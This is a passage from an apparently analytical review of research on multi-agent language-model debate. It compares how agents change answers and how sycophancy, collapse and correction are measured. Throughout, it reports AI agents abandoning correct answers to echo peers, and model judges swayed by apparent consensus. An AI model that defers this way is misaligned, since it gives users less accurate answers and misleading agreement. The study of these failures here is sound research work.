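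Qian also secretly told one member of a mixed pair to oppose its peer's conclusion. The peers argued back, which is the opposite of the disagreement collapse described in the next section. They leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7% when the same debates ran normally. But they switched options only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% normally.

Qian's explanation is that the members knew much the same things, so they rarely had anything new to tell one another. The proposed remedy, which the study did not test, is to give them different information or tools.

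An agent can also change its answer without discarding the reasoning behind the old one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) studied factual questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. When agents switched to a unanimous majority's answer, their internal activity often still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. So an agent that states agreement or changes its answer has not necessarily adopted its peers' reasoning.

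### Neutral answers and one-sided verdicts

Whether a model takes a side also depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people and have two defensible answers, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings. "Neutral" here means that the model took neither side, not that it rated a text as neutral.

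The researchers tested five models, all now old, in several jobs. As answerers, the models could call a question debatable. As judges, they compared a short statement for each side and could declare a tie, or scored the statements separately from 0 to 10, where equal scores counted as neutral. In the debates, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. These are the percentages of neutral results on 100 controversial questions from the website ProCon:

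| Model | Answering | Comparing statements | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.0 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0 | 0.3 | 31.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 0.3 | 26.0 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0 | 13.0 | 30.3 | 37.5 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve neutrality, and models were clearly less neutral with debate than when they answered directly. But a debate always ends with a judge comparing two sides, so a fairer baseline is a judge that compares two statements without a debate. Debate produced more ties than this baseline for all five models in the table, and in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset in the study. The loss of neutrality seems to come from asking a model to pick a winner, and debate partly reversed it.

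The judges' prompt asked about qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so a judge could pick the "yes" side for arguing better and still think the question open. The researchers also say that judges kept their initial stance whoever was debating. Their evidence is that each judge's rate of ties stayed about the same when the debaters changed, but a steady rate of ties doesn't show that a judge kept choosing the same side.

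In the answering task, neutrality also depended on the prompt. When GPT-4o's prompt no longer offered a neutral option, the share of neutral answers fell from 94% to 78% on the ProCon questions and from 85% to 31% on questions with conflicting evidence online. A rating debate could similarly hide uncertainty if it offers "biased" and "neutral" but not "contested" or "unclear".

### A neutral agent between a Republican and a Democrat

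*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) let agents change their positions during a debate, whereas *Arbiters of Ambivalence* required debaters to defend their assigned sides to the end. A Republican agent and a Democrat agent tried to persuade a third agent with no stated politics, whose basic prompt said only that it was Sam, an American. The topics were abortion, gun control, illegal immigration and a polluting factory. The main tests used Llama 3.2, with ten debates per topic and ten rounds in each. A small model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a proposition, such as that the United States should adopt strict gun control.

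The neutral agent was meant to be open to persuasion, but it mostly stayed where it started, closer to the Democrat than to the Republican. The Republican moved more, usually towards the other two. The neutral agent's leaning therefore came from the underlying model rather than from debating the Democrat. Leaving an agent without a political role did not make it politically neutral, just as a judge without a strict or lenient role still has its own severity.

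The drift was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On abortion, the neutral agent stayed in the middle. On gun control, the Republican first became more supportive of stricter laws, then more opposed to them. All three agents opposed the factory, and the Republican's opposition grew. Speaking order also affected average scores on three of the four topics. All the agents started further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing statements.

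To measure late shifts, Bandaru and colleagues compared an agent's last score with its opening score and its average in the middle rounds:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{middle}}-A_{\text{last}}}{A_{\text{middle}}-A_{\text{first}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the agent returned to its opening score, 0 means that it stayed at its average score from the middle of the debate, and a negative value means that it moved further from its opening score. When the program announced the closing statement, the average value was 0.43 for the neutral agent, 0.09 for the Democrat and −2.18 for the Republican. At −2.18, a Republican that opened at 6 and averaged 5.5 in the middle would finish at about 4.4. Without the announcement, the Republican's average value was −0.03, so the same agent would finish at about 5.5.

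The researchers read this as a return to the model's underlying Democratic leaning. A simpler possibility is that the prompt caused it, since the closing statements were meant to reflect any shifts in opinion. The ratio also becomes very large when an agent's middle average is close to its opening score, so a few debates could account for much of the −2.18. The scores describe what the agents said, and a Republican agent asked to finish gracefully could sound more moderate without choosing a different policy. Unlike Qian, this study did not measure that difference.

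### Why opinions stayed put while scores moved

The changes in Qian's study were small, while strict and lenient judges of essays converged quickly. The two experiments differed in several ways, so any explanation for this contrast is an inference.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. A member can lose some confidence in "approve" without switching to "disapprove", and a count of switches misses that change. A judge scoring an essay can record a small change by taking one point off organization and keeping the other scores the same. Qwen's rating of its own paragraph fell by almost a point while its chosen option stayed the same, so the same debates looked less static on a graded measure. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the survey questions also had graded answers, such as "mostly agree" and "completely agree".

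The prompts also differed in how much they encouraged judges to change their answers. Song and colleagues called the later rounds "adjustment" rounds and required a note on adjustments for every criterion, although judges were free to keep their scores. Qian instructed members not to change their position "merely because you were asked to report it". The essay judges' disagreement also came largely from their strict and lenient instructions, while Qian's members began with their own answers and often agreed from the start.

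How often a model changes its opinion in a debate may depend heavily on which models are debating. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave models of the same generation the same prompt and had them assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", chosen because commenters disagreed about them. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% of disputes against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its own in 41.2%. The two had initially disagreed on only 46.4% of disputes, so Gemini gave up its first verdict in almost nine out of ten of those they debated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict in 28 to 34% of disputes.

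GPT-4.1 resisted changing its verdict only after it had given one. When the models answered in turn and it came after Claude, it immediately agreed with Claude's verdict in nearly 90% of disputes. Similarly, when Ni hid the agents' own earlier answers from them, the small model Qwen3.5-4B switched to the majority answer on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Together with the jump in Qwen's probabilities, this suggests that models are less likely to change their position when they can see their first answer. This effect can't explain why the essay scores converged, though, because the essay judges were also told to review their own previous scores.

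Instructions could change verdicts as well as tone. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen's instructions gave consensus the same priority as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often, GPT-4.1 most of all. They report that consensus did not become more common, but in their figures unresolved disputes fell from 17.4% to 7.3% between GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% between GPT-4.1 and Claude. Disputes between Claude and Gemini rose slightly.

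A direct test would have Qian's models score the Korean essays under both sets of prompts, with and without strict and lenient roles. If their scores still differed under Qian's prompts but converged under the adjustment prompts, the instructions would explain much of the difference. If the scores still differed under both, the models would be the more likely cause.

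## Measuring sycophancy between agents

Dietrich counted movement towards a peer's score as sycophancy, but an agent can also move because the peer made a good argument. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy more narrowly, as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its task. They tested for it with questions that have known answers, so they could see when an agent gave up a correct answer.

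### Four group states

Yao and colleagues sort each round of a debate into one of four states:

| | At least one agent is right | No agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| All agents agree | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
| Agents disagree | Positive disagreement | Negative disagreement |

The Disagreement Collapse Rate (DCR) is the share of debates that start in positive disagreement but don't end in positive agreement, out of all debates that start in positive disagreement. Positive disagreement means that at least one agent has the right answer and at least one other doesn't.

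The Negative Agreement Rate (NAR) looks at single rounds. According to the text of the paper, it measures how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. The formula uses the state of the group instead:

$$\mathrm{NAR}=\frac{\text{rounds that go from positive disagreement to no agent being right}}{\text{rounds that start in positive disagreement}}.$$

In these six invented debates between two agents, the correct answer is always A:

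| Debate | First answers | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, A | A, A | Positive agreement |
| 2 | A, B | B, B | B, B | Negative agreement |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | A, B | Positive disagreement |
| 4 | B, A | A, B | A, A | Positive agreement |
| 5 | A, C | B, C | C, C | Negative agreement |
| 6 | A, A | A, A | A, A | Positive agreement |

Debates 1 to 5 start in positive disagreement, and debates 2, 3 and 5 fail to reach positive agreement, so the DCR is 3/5, or 60%. Debates 1, 2 and 5 each have one round that starts in positive disagreement, and debates 3 and 4 each have two, which makes seven rounds. In two of the seven, no agent ends with the right answer, so the NAR is 2/7, or 29%.

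In debate 4, the agents swap answers in the first round. One abandons a correct answer and the other adopts it, so the group stays in positive disagreement and the formula does not count the change. Counting every abandoned answer, as the text describes, would give 3/7, or 43%.

Debate 3 counts as a collapse even though neither agent gave in. The DCR measures whether a group settles on a right answer that one of its members already had, and a group that is still split has not settled. With two agents and no judge, a split also leaves the group without an answer. But the agent that held on to A was the opposite of sycophantic, so a high DCR can come from stubborn agents as well as sycophantic ones. In a group of three, a final 2–1 majority for the right answer would count as a collapse even though it would win a vote.

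### Debates with and without a judge

Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step thinking mode turned off, and Llama 3.3 70B. The questions were 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and the validation set of CommonsenseQA. Two or three agents debated for five rounds. In one design, the debaters' own answers decided the result. In the other, a Qwen3-32B judge read the debate and had to pick one debater's answer. These are the MMLU-Pro results, in percentages:

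| Team | Best single model | Accuracy, no judge | DCR, no judge | Accuracy, judge | DCR, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 45.8 |
| Two Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 36.8 |
| One of each | 66.5 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 |
| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 31.7 | 72.8 | 36.4 |
| Three Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 66.3 | 31.3 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 | 27.5 | 74.2 | 36.8 |
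| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 72.3 | 51.3 |

On CommonsenseQA, pairs without a judge had a DCR of 80 to 86%, and groups of three had 43 to 52%. Across both question sets, debate without a judge beat the best single model in the team in only 7 of 14 cases. Most of those wins came from groups of three. The study did not compare them with a vote on the agents' first answers, so the wins may come from having more agents rather than from the debate.

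Debate with a judge beat the best single debater in all 14 cases. But the judge was the stronger of the two models, which helped the Llama teams. On both question sets, Llama teams with a Qwen judge were still slightly less accurate than Qwen answering alone.

The collapse rates with and without a judge are hard to compare. A judge always makes a decision, so no debate can end in disagreement, and the DCR becomes the judge's error rate on disputed questions. For the team of two Qwen agents and one Llama, adding the judge raised the DCR from 27.5% to 36.8% even though accuracy also rose. The judge may have ruled only on the disputes left unresolved by the debate, which would be the harder ones. Some of the judge's rates also match fractions with small denominators (36.84% is 7/19, and 31.25% is 5/16), so they may be based on only a few disputes.

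### Grading sycophancy with a model

Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy itself by having GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echoing. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, these scores correlated strongly with NAR for debaters (r = 0.902) and less strongly with DCR for judges (r = 0.639).

The researchers infer that sycophancy causes the collapses. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the grader's instructions list changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one already meets the first half of that description, changing an answer to match others. The correlation also compares whole settings, such as two Llamas or three Qwens, which differ in more than sycophancy.

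Llama was more sycophantic than Qwen by this measure, and pairs of agents were more sycophantic than groups of three. Sycophancy scores also rose in later rounds, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping the debate after two or three.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues gave the debaters prompts with eight levels of agreeableness. A level 8 agent, the "peacemaker", has to please the other agents even if that makes it less accurate. Despite its name, the level 1 "troublemaker" only has to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing.

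Two peacemakers generally did badly, but the best combination depended on the team. In CommonsenseQA debates between Qwen and Llama, two troublemakers did best, with 82.1% accuracy, compared with 81.0% without these prompts and 79.0% for the worst combination. In debates among one Llama and two Qwens, a peacemaker with troublemakers did best. The paper's general advice to mix the two types therefore doesn't fit its results for Qwen–Llama pairs.

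The gains were also small. The best of 45 prompt combinations for two Qwen agents beat the ordinary prompts by only 0.25 points, and picking the best of 45 on the same questions would produce some gain by chance. Bad prompts could do more harm. On MMLU-Pro, the best and worst combinations for Qwen and Llama were 5.9 points apart. Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

These prompts describe how an agent should treat its peers, whereas Song and colleagues' strict and lenient prompts described how it should score. A rating debate could use the level 1 prompt without pushing scores up or down, though nobody has shown that this would improve ratings.

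### Counting corrections as well as collapses

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counts changes in both directions, because an agent that never changes its mind avoids sycophancy but also can't learn from a peer. A collapse occurs when a correct majority becomes a wrong one, and a correction is the reverse. Unlike the DCR, this definition doesn't account for a lone dissenter.

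In one example, three copies of GLM-4.6 answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate made 6 of the 152 correct majority answers wrong and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong ones. Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, although 11 answers had changed between right and wrong.

In 6,525 debates among copies of four small open models, the majority answer changed from wrong to right 804 times (corrections) and from right to wrong 251 times (collapses). Keeping the first majority answer every time would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Some of the corrections may only have broken ties, though. When three agents gave three different answers, the program counted the alphabetically first one as the majority, which makes the vote before the debate look worse than it needs to.

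How often an agent changes its answer is a poor guide to whether the changes are harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama's groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Claude's lost 2.2%. Groups of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini lost correct majorities even less often, once each in 200 debates.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied debates that include weaker models. Groups of three debated for two rounds, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weakest model, Mistral-7B. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a vote on the first answers.

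| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |

Replacing one Llama with Mistral roughly doubled the accuracy lost through debate on all three question sets. Each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions, and the accuracies have standard errors of up to about four points, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any single difference. A mixed team with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU, but all ten teams in the study lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

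Overall, agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. That alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because a model that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. But agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues then promised the agents a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, which became more frequent in many cases.

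### Two attempts to reduce sycophancy

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) presents a system that checks for agents echoing each other. It flags a debate when most agents swap answers, or when they adopt a peer's answer with nearly the same explanation. It also flags debates that have stalled. A fine-tuned GPT-4o then rewrites the question, and the agents try again.

In ordinary debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 21 to 42% of interactions were sycophantic by the researchers' measure, depending on the dataset. They report that rewriting the question reduced sycophancy by 7 to 30%. A team of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o scored 80% with the full system on a set of questions with several constraints, and 63% without the rewriting. On trivia questions, the team scored 77% with the full system and 43% without the rewriting.

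These gains may not come from reduced sycophancy. The rewriting model receives only the original question, not the debate, so it can't respond to whatever the agents were echoing. Its rewritten questions average 100 words instead of 30, remove irrelevant details and add steps to follow, which might help a single agent too. The method also assumes that each question has one correct answer, as its designers acknowledge, and they trained the rewriting model on questions with known answers.

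In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) told agents how sycophantic their peers were. They first measured how often each of six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, endorsed a user's claim that it disagreed with when asked neutrally. The models then discussed a user's claim about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and each saw its peers ranked from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The accuracy of the final majority rose by 10.5 percentage points.

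The rankings describe deference to a user, which may differ from deference to other agents. The user in the test was also always wrong, which is a serious weakness. An agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, so the higher accuracy might partly reflect a greater readiness to contradict the user. The explanation of the labels also mentioned "the user's incorrect stance". Random labels generally reduced sycophancy less than the real ones, so the rankings probably helped, but the test needed some users who were right.

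Neither method changes the models themselves. Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human feedback, which can reward agreement. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models from four families, which had not had this training, also tend to replace right answers with peers' wrong ones. They conclude that the later training did not create the problem and partly reduces it.

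### Measures for ratings without a known answer

The DCR and NAR can't be calculated for an ordinary rating debate, because nobody can say which agent had the correct score. A researcher with human ratings for a sample of texts could count how often an agent moves away from those ratings. But this treats the ratings as correct, which makes little sense if the raters disagreed.

An experimenter can also show an agent a random score, with no reasons attached, and present it as a peer's. If the agent then changes its rating because of that score, no argument can have caused the change, whatever the right rating is. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a similar test in which they showed single judges a random earlier score.

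Another approach is to judge how the agents reached agreement. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose four such measures for debates in which agents take positions from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A model grades the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. In every measure except balance, a change of position counts for more when it is better reasoned.

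- **Engagement** is the average size of the agents' changes, weighted by the quality of their reasons.
- **Responsiveness** is how often an agent moves closer to the average of its peers' previous positions, with the same weighting.
- **Influence asymmetry** measures whether the agents mostly move towards one peer.
- **Balance** measures whether they converge gradually.

For influence asymmetry, an agent earns credit each time another agent moves closer to its previous position, and the credit is larger if the other agent gives better reasons for the move. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all the credit among $A$ agents,

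$$\text{asymmetry}=1+\frac{\sum_a p_a\log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. For balance, let $C_{\text{total}}$ be the total fall in the standard deviation of the positions, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in one round, $V$ the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing, and $T$ the number of rounds. Then

$$\text{balance}=\left(1-\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}+\varepsilon}\right)\left(1-\frac{V}{T-2}\right),$$

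where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Here are two invented debates among three agents, assuming perfect marks for reasoning:

| | Sudden agreement | Gradual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −1, 1, 2 | −1, 1, 2 |
| Round 2 | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Round 3 | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Engagement | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Influence asymmetry | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Balance | 0.00 | 0.38 |

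Asymmetry and balance both identify the debate in which two agents immediately gave in to the first. They can't show that giving in was a mistake, since the first agent may have spotted a fabricated quotation. Engagement is higher in that debate because the agents changed their ratings more. Engagement would reveal sycophancy only if the grader gave the agents poor marks for their reasons.

The asymmetry measure also doesn't account for how far agents move. In the earlier DeGroot example, the lenient agent moved four times as far as the strict one, but each moved towards the other in every round. If the grader rated their reasons equally, the asymmetry would be 0, even though the strict agent's first score had 80% of the weight. Crediting agents by how far their peers move would probably suit ratings better.

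### How well the process measures work

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately introducing faults into debates among GPT-4o agents. Each measure changed most in response to the fault it was meant to detect. Engagement fell by 81% when agents refused to change their positions, and balance fell by 76% when they converged too early. When agents were told to agree without evidence, all four measures worsened, by 31 to 64%, so no single measure identifies sycophancy.

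The researchers also had people compare 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics, without seeing the measures. The combined measures matched people's preferences 70 to 75% of the time. A model asked to judge the debates matched them 56 to 63% of the time, and using whether the agents had reached consensus to predict preferences was little better than guessing. However, the researchers had told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are close to what the measures calculate. The result shows that the measures capture those qualities fairly well, but not that debates with those qualities produce better ratings.

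The evidence about accuracy comes from 100 MMLU-Pro questions. When most agents were wrong at first, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. Accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, so maximizing them would be a mistake. The models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 14B) are old, and nobody has checked whether the measures predict closeness to human ratings of essays or news.

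### Can apparent consensus mislead the grader?

All the process measures except balance rely on a model to grade the agents' reasoning, and that model may itself be biased toward agreement. *The Formalism Trap* (Shehata and Li, 2026) examined 22,500 answers by GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to coding, research and conversation tasks. The prompts contained misleading information and described a fictitious group of peer models. A judge from a different model family then scored how well each answer supported its claims, on a scale from 1 to 5.

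Shehata and Li converted this score to a 0-to-1 scale and subtracted 1 if the answer was marked correct. A result above 0.5 means a wrong answer got a 4 or 5 for its evidence. This happened in about 8.7% of cases. Answers with labels such as "social conformity" were much more likely to score above 0.5, which the researchers take as a sign that echoing a consensus misleads judges.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Gemini 3 Flash assigned the labels after seeing the whole record, including the judge's score and whether the answer was correct. One of the labels that predicted a misled judge was "evaluator capture", which is another name for the outcome. The paper also describes the mark for correctness as the judge's own verdict in some places and as an objective measure in others. If it was the judge's verdict, the judge knew the answer was wrong and still thought it well argued,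 which isn't necessarily an error.

The study covered only tasks with definite answers, and Shehata and Li leave open whether the same thing happens with subjective ones. Anyone using the process measures on ratings could test the grader by having it score the same messages twice, once with every mention of the other agents' agreement removed. Balance doesn't depend on the grader, and a researcher could calculate a version of influence asymmetry from the scores alone by giving every move the same credit. Even then, an agent that moves towards a peer might have made the same move alone, so the researcher would also need a no-peer control.

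## Separating peer influence from unstable answers

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it without seeing its peers' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having the same agents reconsider the same questions with and without them. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could also count how often the peers helped.

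### One first answer and three second answers

Five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They disagreed on 1,048 of these, and the analysis covers 1,040, or 5,200 individual answers. Each agent then answered each disputed question again in three separate calls, which all started from its first answer:

- **Alone:** the agent saw its own first answer and reconsidered the question.
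- **Peers' answers:** it also saw the other four agents' answers.
- **Answers with reasons:** it saw the other agents' answers and their reasoning.

The prompts were otherwise the same and never mentioned a majority or asked for consensus.

Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, which Hao and colleagues call reconsideration instability. They changed 46.9% when they could see their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they could also see the peers' reasons. In 55% of the cases where agents changed an answer after seeing only their peers' answers, they also changed it when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same answer. Some of the disagreement collapses that Yao and colleagues counted may also have come from this instability.

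To isolate the peers' influence, the researchers looked at the 3,277 cases in which an agent had kept its answer when alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer once it could see one.

That figure probably overstates the peers' influence, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4o gave different answers to two identical calls 22.4% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. An agent that kept its answer when it reconsidered alone might have changed it on a second try, and some of those chance changes would have matched a peer's answer. Having each agent reconsider alone a second time would have shown how often this happened.

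Instability also depends on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

### Corrections, new errors and swaps

The table sorts switches to a peer's answer into those that correct a mistake, those that create one, and those that replace one wrong answer with another.

| Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
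|---|---|---|---|
| Changed alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Stable alone, switched on seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Switched only on seeing reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Agents that reconsidered alone corrected 275 more answers than they spoiled. Among the agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, those who then changed after seeing their peers' answers corrected only 54 more than they spoiled. The agents in the last row had kept their answers both times, and when they also saw their peers' reasons, they spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected.

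These counts may understate how useful peers are, because a peer can correct an agent only if the peer is right. Of the stable agents that started with a wrong answer, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues therefore compared two rates. Harmful adoption is the percentage of initially correct agents that switched to a peer's wrong answer. Beneficial adoption is the percentage of initially wrong agents with at least one correct peer that switched to the right answer.

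| Peers sharing the agent's first answer | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasons | Beneficial, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

When agents saw only answers, with the same mix of support on both sides, beneficial adoption was 33.1% and harmful adoption was 24.4%. When they also saw reasons, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%. So these agents leaned somewhat towards the truth, unlike those in the martingale argument, which only count answers.

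The exception is the agent that was right when all four peers disagreed with it. It gave up its correct answer 68% of the time, and 96% of the time when the peers supplied reasons. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included the agent's earlier answer but not its reasoning. A lone correct agent therefore read four arguments for other answers and none for its own.

In another experiment, the researchers chose the peers' answers themselves. They took 250 questions on which an agent had been wrong and had kept its answer when alone, then showed it four peer answers without reasons. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The cleanest comparison is between no correct peers and one, because three peers agreed on a wrong answer in both cases. Accuracy rose by only 8.4 points there. It rose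 by another 47 points with a second correct peer, but that change also removed the wrong majority.

Agents were thus easiest to correct when the correction didn't change the group's vote. If three of an agent's four peers are right, the group of five already has a correct majority.

### Better individual answers, the same group answer

The next table shows the accuracy of individual answers on the disputed questions, the accuracy of the majority vote on all 4,900 questions, and the average cost.

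| Stage | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Alone | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Answers with reasons | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full debate produced about 190 more correct individual answers than having agents reconsider alone, but it didn't produce more correct majorities. It corrected 107 wrong majorities and made 107 correct ones wrong.

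For example, suppose five agents answer three questions. After they reconsider alone, 3 agents are correct on the first question, 3 on the second and 2 on the third. After a debate, the numbers are 5, 2 and 3. Debate gives 10 correct answers instead of 8, but the majority is right on two questions out of three in both cases. Two of the added correct answers are on the first question, where the majority was already right. The majority changes from right to wrong on the second question and from wrong to right on the third.

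Batra and colleagues similarly found that groups tended to reinforce existing majorities. When groups of three moved from a 2–1 split to full agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

The full debate used 57% more tokens than lone reconsideration, but both totals include the same five first answers, and only about a fifth of the questions went to a second round. In the second round alone, the debate used about 3.6 times as many tokens. Neither condition was compared with a vote among more than five independent answers, which might have matched the 1.1-point gain over the first vote.

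### How much the models differed

Three models that answered the same 4,900 questions had very different levels of instability. The last column follows from the paper's counts.

| Model | Disputed questions analysed | Changed alone | Adopted a peer's answer, if stable alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 39% |

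Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when working alone but only 48% when it could see its peers' answers. The peers seem to have made its answers more stable, but a researcher who ran only the debate might conclude the opposite, because about half the answers changed. The models disagreed on different sets of questions, so percentages for different models aren't directly comparable.

Hao and colleagues also tested how reasons affect the spread of a wrong answer. One invented peer gave a wrong answer, either with no argument or with a plausible but false one. The false argument raised the rate of adopting the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen. Vague text with no specific argument raised GPT-4o's rate to 78.2% but lowered DeepSeek's to 11.8%.

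GPT-4o's rates in this test are too high to apply to ordinary debates. The researchers picked cases where the model seemed easy to mislead, and they told it that its previous answer had been correct even when it hadn't. In 193 of the 500 cases, the peer's wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had originally given. The increase from adding an argument is more informative than the rates.

Telling agents to resist their peers did not detectably change accuracy. The researchers took the 20% of agents most likely to switch and told them to change their first answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong. Agents then adopted both harmful and beneficial answers from their peers less often.

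### Debate, lone revision and irrelevant text

Bertalanič and Fortuna made a similar comparison with ten copies of a model over three rounds, and added a condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with large, awkward numbers. MMLU-Hard covers college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. The accuracies are for the team's vote, except in the "one answer" column.

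| Model and questions | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
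| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored below revising alone in every row, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Each row except Qwen on GSM-Hard rests on only 100 questions, run three times. Comparing debate only with a single answer would have made debate look helpful, because it more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard, but so did revising alone.

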